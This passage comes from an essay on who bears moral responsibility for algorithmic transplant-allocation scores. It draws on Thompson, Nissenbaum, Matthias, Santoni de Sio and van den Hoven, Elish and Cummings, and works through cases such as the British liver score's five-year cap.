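3. When several people contribute to an outcome, the last one who could freely have prevented it is responsible for it.
4. So the reviewing clinician is responsible for who gets the organ.

Clinicians can accept or refuse organs, but the principle about the last free choice is doubtful. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* describes similar doctrines in American law, under which a skilled professional who stands between a manufacturer and the end user can break the chain of causation back to the manufacturer. That may be a workable way to decide who pays, but as a moral principle it excuses too many people. If a pharmacist supplies the wrong drug and a nurse gives it without reading the label, the pharmacist is still at fault. The philosopher John Ladd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of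 Philosophy, pointed out that one person's being responsible does not mean that others are not.

A more modest version would hold the clinician responsible without excusing anyone else, but it must still specify what the clinician is responsible for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its later entry that it makes no sense to blame people for an accident they could not have avoided by acting differently. A's surgeon could have withheld the lung from A but usually could not have sent it to B.

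But if B was next, refusing the lung for A would have sent it to B, so the surgeon's inability to redirect it is not a complete excuse. However, the surgeon probably did not know who was next or how ill that person was, and owed loyalty to A. The duty to A therefore helps excuse the surgeon, as do the limits of a veto.

The argument is much stronger when passing over one patient amounts to choosing another. A centre that practises list diving picks the recipient, as does a British surgeon who allocates a liver from a donor after circulatory death. American coordinators come close to doing so when they skip patients. These people choose between patients and should be ready to give a reason.

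For a surgeon who thinks the ranking is unjust but works within it, "If I refused, someone else would accept" is a poor excuse. Thompson points out that everyone else could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible. A better reply is that refusing would hurt A and leave the rule unchanged. The place to object is the committee that sets the rule, and a surgeon who has noticed an unfair pattern for years without mentioning it may deserve some blame.

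### The people who fixed the comparison

The case against the designers concerns decisions made long before the offer:

1. Whoever chooses the aim, the target variable, the time horizon and the weights fixes how the software compares every pair of patients.
2. These people choose freely and have time to find out what their choices will do.
3. People are responsible for the foreseeable effects of what they freely choose.
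4. So the designers are responsible for the order in which patients rank.

This conclusion applies to the order of the list, not to who receives an organ, because clinicians may decline offers and coordinators may skip patients. Within that limit the argument is persuasive, though designers can still reply that they were following instructions or could not foresee how other people would use their work.

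Following instructions excuses people only where the instructions left them no choice. A programmer whose specification gave 25 points each to urgency and benefit had no choice about how to weigh the two. The lung committee did, because the federal regulation lists aims without a rule for weighing them. The British working unit had to look for the fewest deaths and the longest survival, and the second aim is, if anything, a reason to count survival beyond five years.

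People sometimes have to choose among options that someone else has fixed, as the lung committee did in 2025 when it advised against changing the weights but named the fallback that the Board then adopted. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses an old thought experiment in which a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner for execution, or the captain will have them all shot. It cites Frances Kamm's view that responsibility for the death traces back to the captain, who created the choice. The committee members who chose the fallback were in a very mild version of Jim's position. They should answer for their judgment that it was the least bad change, and the Board should answer for making a change at all.

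Designers cannot foresee every use of their software. APACHE began as a way to compare hospitals, and its developers can hardly answer for every threshold that others later attached to it. But Thompson argues that officials can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By this standard, the designers of the British liver score could not claim ignorance of the five-year cap's effect after a patient group described it in 2015.

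The score's odd treatment of cancer is harder to judge, because it appeared only when someone scored the same patient with both models. The designers could have run that fairly simple test before the launch, which counts against them. The delay in correcting the problem is easier to judge, because the problem was foreseeable by then, though the pandemic may explain some of the delay.

### What a programmer still owes

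Don Gotterbarn, who helped write a code of ethics for the computing profession, thinks programmers owe more than working code, which suggests that they keep some responsibility even when a committee answers for the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his complaints that designers blame clients for inadequate specifications, and that words like "bug" and "computer error" discourage programmers from seeing errors as their own.

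Testing is the clearest duty. In 2019 someone released an untested change that altered the British liver lists for eight days, and no instruction about values could excuse the failure to test it. Programmers can also test the specification itself by taking an imaginary patient, changing one fact at a time and checking how the score changes. Adding cancer would have exposed the anomaly, and raising the age from 30 to 60 would have shown what Sarah Meredith later discovered with a web app. Programmers have no special authority to decide whether such a result is fair, but they can report it to the committee that has that authority.

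Designers also have a duty to disclose what the specification leaves open, such as how to handle a missing blood test or a tie. The UNOS data scientists did this well when they asked how many decimal places to use. Deborah Johnson and John Mulvey, whose work the encyclopedia also describes, compare a designer to a trusted adviser whose expertise is there to improve the client's decision. On this model, a programmer who quietly picks a default for missing test results has taken a decision away from the committee, even if the default is sensible. Users need disclosure too. A surgeon should know, for instance, that the liver score's original data contained few waiting-list deaths after two years.

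Programmers should rarely refuse to code a ranking rule. A programmer who would have given urgency 40% of the weight should not refuse to code 50%, because that would replace a public decision with a private opinion. Programmers should refuse when an instruction is unlawful or dangerous, or when it would hide something that patients are entitled to know. It would be dangerous, for example, to release a change to the match run without checking whether it drops people from the list. A programmer told to do this should first warn someone with the authority to stop the release, who may not know about the danger. If that fails, the programmer should refuse even if someone else will do the work, as a surgeon should when told to do something dangerous.

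In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, published on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that developers have obligations even when nobody can fairly blame them. Parents apologise for what their child breaks, and Goetze thinks that the people who make and run software have a similar connection to its decisions. On this view, they should explain those decisions, apologise to anyone harmed, fix the faults and replace a system that nobody can explain.

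This is what Meredith should have received when staff told her she wouldn't understand. The comparison with parents works less well for repairs. A programmer cannot change the liver score until a committee agrees, and some agreed changes went unimplemented for more than five years. Programmers also change jobs. The duty to explain and repair a score should therefore fall mainly on the organisation that runs it, which can set aside staff and money for this.

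### Many hands and learning machines

If the surgeon controls too little and each designer did only part of the work, perhaps nobody is responsible:

1. A ranking is the work of many people, each of whom contributes a small part.
2. Full responsibility for an outcome requires control over it and knowledge of it.
3. No contributor had enough of either.
4. So nobody is fully responsible.

The race term in estimates of kidney function fits this argument well, because it took choices by two separate groups to make Black patients wait longer.

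Thompson (1980), who named the problem of many hands, was writing about government officials. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everyone collectively, and Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the problem to computers and identified four barriers to accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, bring them up to date:

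- Many hands. The people closest to a harm are often not the ones who made the faulty decision.
- Bugs. If everyone treats software errors as a natural hazard, nobody has to answer for a particular one.
- The computer as scapegoat. Once people have blamed the computer, they tend to stop looking for a person. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a bullet for a shooting.
- Ownership without liability. Software companies claim the rights of owners while their terms of service disclaim responsibility for harm.

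These barriers make it harder to find out who is responsible, but they do not show that nobody is. They also matter more in some cases than others. For example, a public body runs the British liver score, so patients at least know where to complain.

Cooper and colleagues add that the excuse about bugs has taken a new form with statistical models. If a model that detects skin cancer is expected to be 94% accurate, its developers can describe any wrong answer as one of the expected 6%. A transplant network could say the same about a patient whose survival it predicted badly. That may be a fair explanation for a single patient. But the old American lung score relied on predictions of survival after transplant that were not much better than guesses, and the decision to rely on them can't be described as one of the model's expected errors.

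Matthias makes a stronger claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004), that nobody can justly be held responsible for what some machines do. Normally, the manufacturer is responsible when a machine departs from its specification, and the operator is responsible when it works as specified. Both know what the machine is supposed to do. But a machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither can predict its behaviour, and it would be unjust to blame them for what they could not control. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face cases in which nobody can be held responsible.

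One of Matthias's own examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, suggests that the gap is smaller than this. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which means it raises more false alarms. Matthias holds that the programmer cannot justly be blamed for a false alarm if users know the program's limits. He may be right, but somebody still decided how many healthy people it was acceptable to frighten for each cancer found, and that person can be asked to defend the decision.

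The formulas that rank transplant patients hardly raise Matthias's problem. Matthias accepts that programmers can be responsible for conventional programs, because anyone can inspect the code and correct it. Anyone with the policy document can inspect the lung score in the same way, and work out why patient C once ranked above patient D and which change reversed their order. The survival equations came from data, but they stay the same until someone replaces them. Readers can usually find out from the record whom to ask about a choice, even if it doesn't give the reasons.

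A tool that retrained itself every month on recent kidney placements would be closer to what Matthias had in mind. It might learn to skip patients from what coordinators did, even if nobody intended it to. Even then, somebody would have decided to let it retrain, and could have kept each version and tested it before use.

Several people can each be responsible enough to matter even if none is fully responsible, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that they divide among themselves. If two nurses each have to check a dose and neither does, each has completely failed to check it. When the Board changed the lung weights by 30 votes to 2, any one of the 30 could truthfully have said that the change would have passed anyway. If that excused one member, it would excuse all of them, and nobody would be responsible for a change that 30 people voted for. Thompson therefore counts an act as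 a cause if it would have been necessary had nothing else been enough to produce the result.

Thompson admits that even after everyone has accepted their share of blame, the harm an organisation did may be much greater than any individual fault. The years of waiting time that Black patients lost seem out of proportion to anything one researcher or committee member did. For such cases, Thompson recommends appointing specific people to watch how the parts of an organisation work together and to change them when necessary, so that it will be clear who failed if those people neglect the job.

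### Answering for the rule and answering for its use

Thompson's proposal leads naturally to a division of responsibility:

1. People should answer for what they have the power and knowledge to change.
2. The institution that runs a list can change the rule and study its effects on thousands of patients.
3. The clinician can examine the patient and judge the organ on offer.
4. So the institution should answer for the rule, and the clinician for applying it.

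This argument concerns accountability, so it can hold even when nobody is to blame. It seems the best of the four, because under it people answer only for matters they can influence. But it works only if someone in the institution is actually in charge of the rule.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a way to check this with their account of "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, though they want to apply it more widely. Putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, they argue, because that person may have too little information or too few options to do more than press a button when a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions:

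- Tracking. The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly.
- Tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

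A ranking can be under meaningful human control even if no surgeon can alter it, because the reasons behind it may be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain tracking with a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. One can test the liver score in a similar way. NHS Blood and Transplant said livers would go to the people who would benefit most. Suppose the 30-year-old's lifetime gain from a transplant rose from 22 years to 40, with all the extra years coming after the fifth. The score would not change, so it does not track that reason. If the relevant reason is to save whoever would die soonest, the score tracks it much better.

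The test cannot settle which reason ought to count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about this, and that a system can be under meaningful human control while being used for a bad aim. Their conditions help establish whether people control a system, not whether it is fair.

Tracing can fail without anyone noticing. In one of their examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody both knows its limits and feels responsible. Something similar could happen in liver allocation, since the statisticians knew how sparse some of the data were and Meredith's doctors knew little about the score.

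To prevent this, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. A surgeon who has 45 minutes to answer an offer cannot start learning about the score then. The calculator recommended in the draft British review would let surgeons try out cases in advance.

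Individuals can also use an institution to avoid blame. Thompson gives the example of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to blame individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Thompson thinks the omission made the commission's findings a poorer guide for future officials, and wants overseers who are both independent and knowledgeable. These qualities can conflict, because the people who know an organisation best often work there. In American lung allocation, for example, the government separated the Board from the network's contractor, and the Board then overruled the specialists on its own committee.

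Mark Bovens, a political scientist whose definition Cooper and colleagues use, treats accountability as a relation between two parties. One has to explain and justify what it did, and the other can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose a penalty. This makes it harder to hide behind an institution's name, because someone has to answer to somebody for something in particular. For the cases already described, it might look like this:

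| What happened | Who should answer | To whom | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| The British score stopped counting at five years | The Liver Advisory Group and NHS Blood and Transplant | Patients on the list | The reasons for the cap, and for keeping it after the 2015 warning |
| An untested change altered the liver lists | The staff and managers who released it | The advisory group and the patients affected | The missing test, and any offers that patients lost |
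| A coordinator placed a kidney out of sequence | The procurement organisation | The skipped patients and HRSA | The reason for leaving the list at that point |
| A centre repeatedly refused kidneys for one patient | The transplant centre | That patient | Each refusal and the reason for it |

Some of these duties, such as explaining refusals to patients, go beyond current rules. It can also be hard to separate a rule from its use. For example, one centre's offer filter works as a rule for every patient there, so the centre should be responsible for it, as a network is for its weights.

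### Blame for the nearest person

Evidence can settle only some of these disagreements. Records can establish what a surgeon is allowed to do with an offer and what the designers knew in 2015. Observation and experiment can show how people assign blame and how responsible they feel. But it is a conceptual question whether the last free choice cancels everyone else's responsibility, or whether sharing responsibility makes each person's part smaller. A survey of surgeons couldn't settle either question, though an example can show that a principle has absurd results.

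In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that blame often falls wrongly on a human operator who had limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with a clogged filter. Elish argues that the attention to the operators' mistakes obscured the role of the people who had designed the controls and run the plant.

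*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. It also quotes Elish on why pilots take the blame when their interaction with an autopilot goes wrong. No certificate covers that interaction, so if the autopilot has worked as certified, the pilot is the only part left that can have failed. The British liver score could create the same problem, because an investigator who looks only for malfunctions will overlook the five-year cap and may examine the surgeon's decisions instead.

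These cases show that people can misplace blame in this way, but not how often they do. Elish relies on a few famous accidents and their press coverage. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that Stuart and Kneer found people less willing to blame an AI for a bad outcome than for a neutral one. Stuart and Kneer suggest that a bad outcome makes people look for a human who can more easily bear the blame, such as the AI's creator. If so, people may sometimes blame the designer rather than the operator. In organ allocation, Meredith complained about the score and the service that ran it, not about her surgeons.

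People who take the blame are in a moral crumple zone only if they have little control. Coordinators who skip patients are under pressure, but they choose which centre to call. They therefore deserve some of the criticism, even if the centres that refuse good kidneys deserve more criticism than they get.

### What an interface does to the user

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings, an engineer, argues that a computer interface can affect how responsible users feel by acting as a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets them separate themselves from the consequences of their actions. Cummings gives the hypothetical example of a doctor using APACHE who says that the computer made the decision to turn off life support.

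The evidence for the buffer is mostly indirect. Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people believed they were giving someone electric shocks. In Cummings's account, 70% refused to continue when they could see the other person, but only 35% did when the person was somewhere else. The experiments varied physical distance and involved no decision-support system. Friedman and Millett interviewed 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. This is more relevant, but blaming a computer in an interview is different from feeling less responsible for one's own patient.

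Cummings also cites an experiment in which 39 of 40 people followed wrong directions from a computer, although they could have checked them. This is automation bias, and it may lead people to follow bad advice even when they feel entirely responsible for the result. Cummings acknowledges that researchers do not clearly understand how people lose a sense of moral responsibility when they work together through interfaces.

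To test whether scores make clinicians feel less responsible, researchers could give them the same difficult cases with and without a score and ask how responsible they felt for each decision. They should also measure whether clinicians who felt less responsible checked the patient's record less carefully, since the feeling alone might make no difference to patients.

The results would need careful interpretation, because surgeons who feel less responsible are sometimes right. A's surgeon has no say in B's rank and should not feel responsible for it. The problem arises when the surgeon also feels less responsible for things they do control, such as judging whether A is well enough for the operation. A surgeon who feels that the computer decided may still get all the blame from a patient's family, and so be both behind a moral buffer and in a moral crumple zone.

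Asking people to account for their decisions may help them catch a system's errors. Cummings describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people using a flight simulator had to justify their strategies and results. They missed fewer problems that the automation had failed to report, followed fewer of its wrong directions and performed better overall. A transplant centre could similarly ask surgeons to write a sentence explaining each refusal. Surgeons could do that honestly because the refusal is their own decision, but if they also had to justify the patient's rank, they could only copy out the policy.
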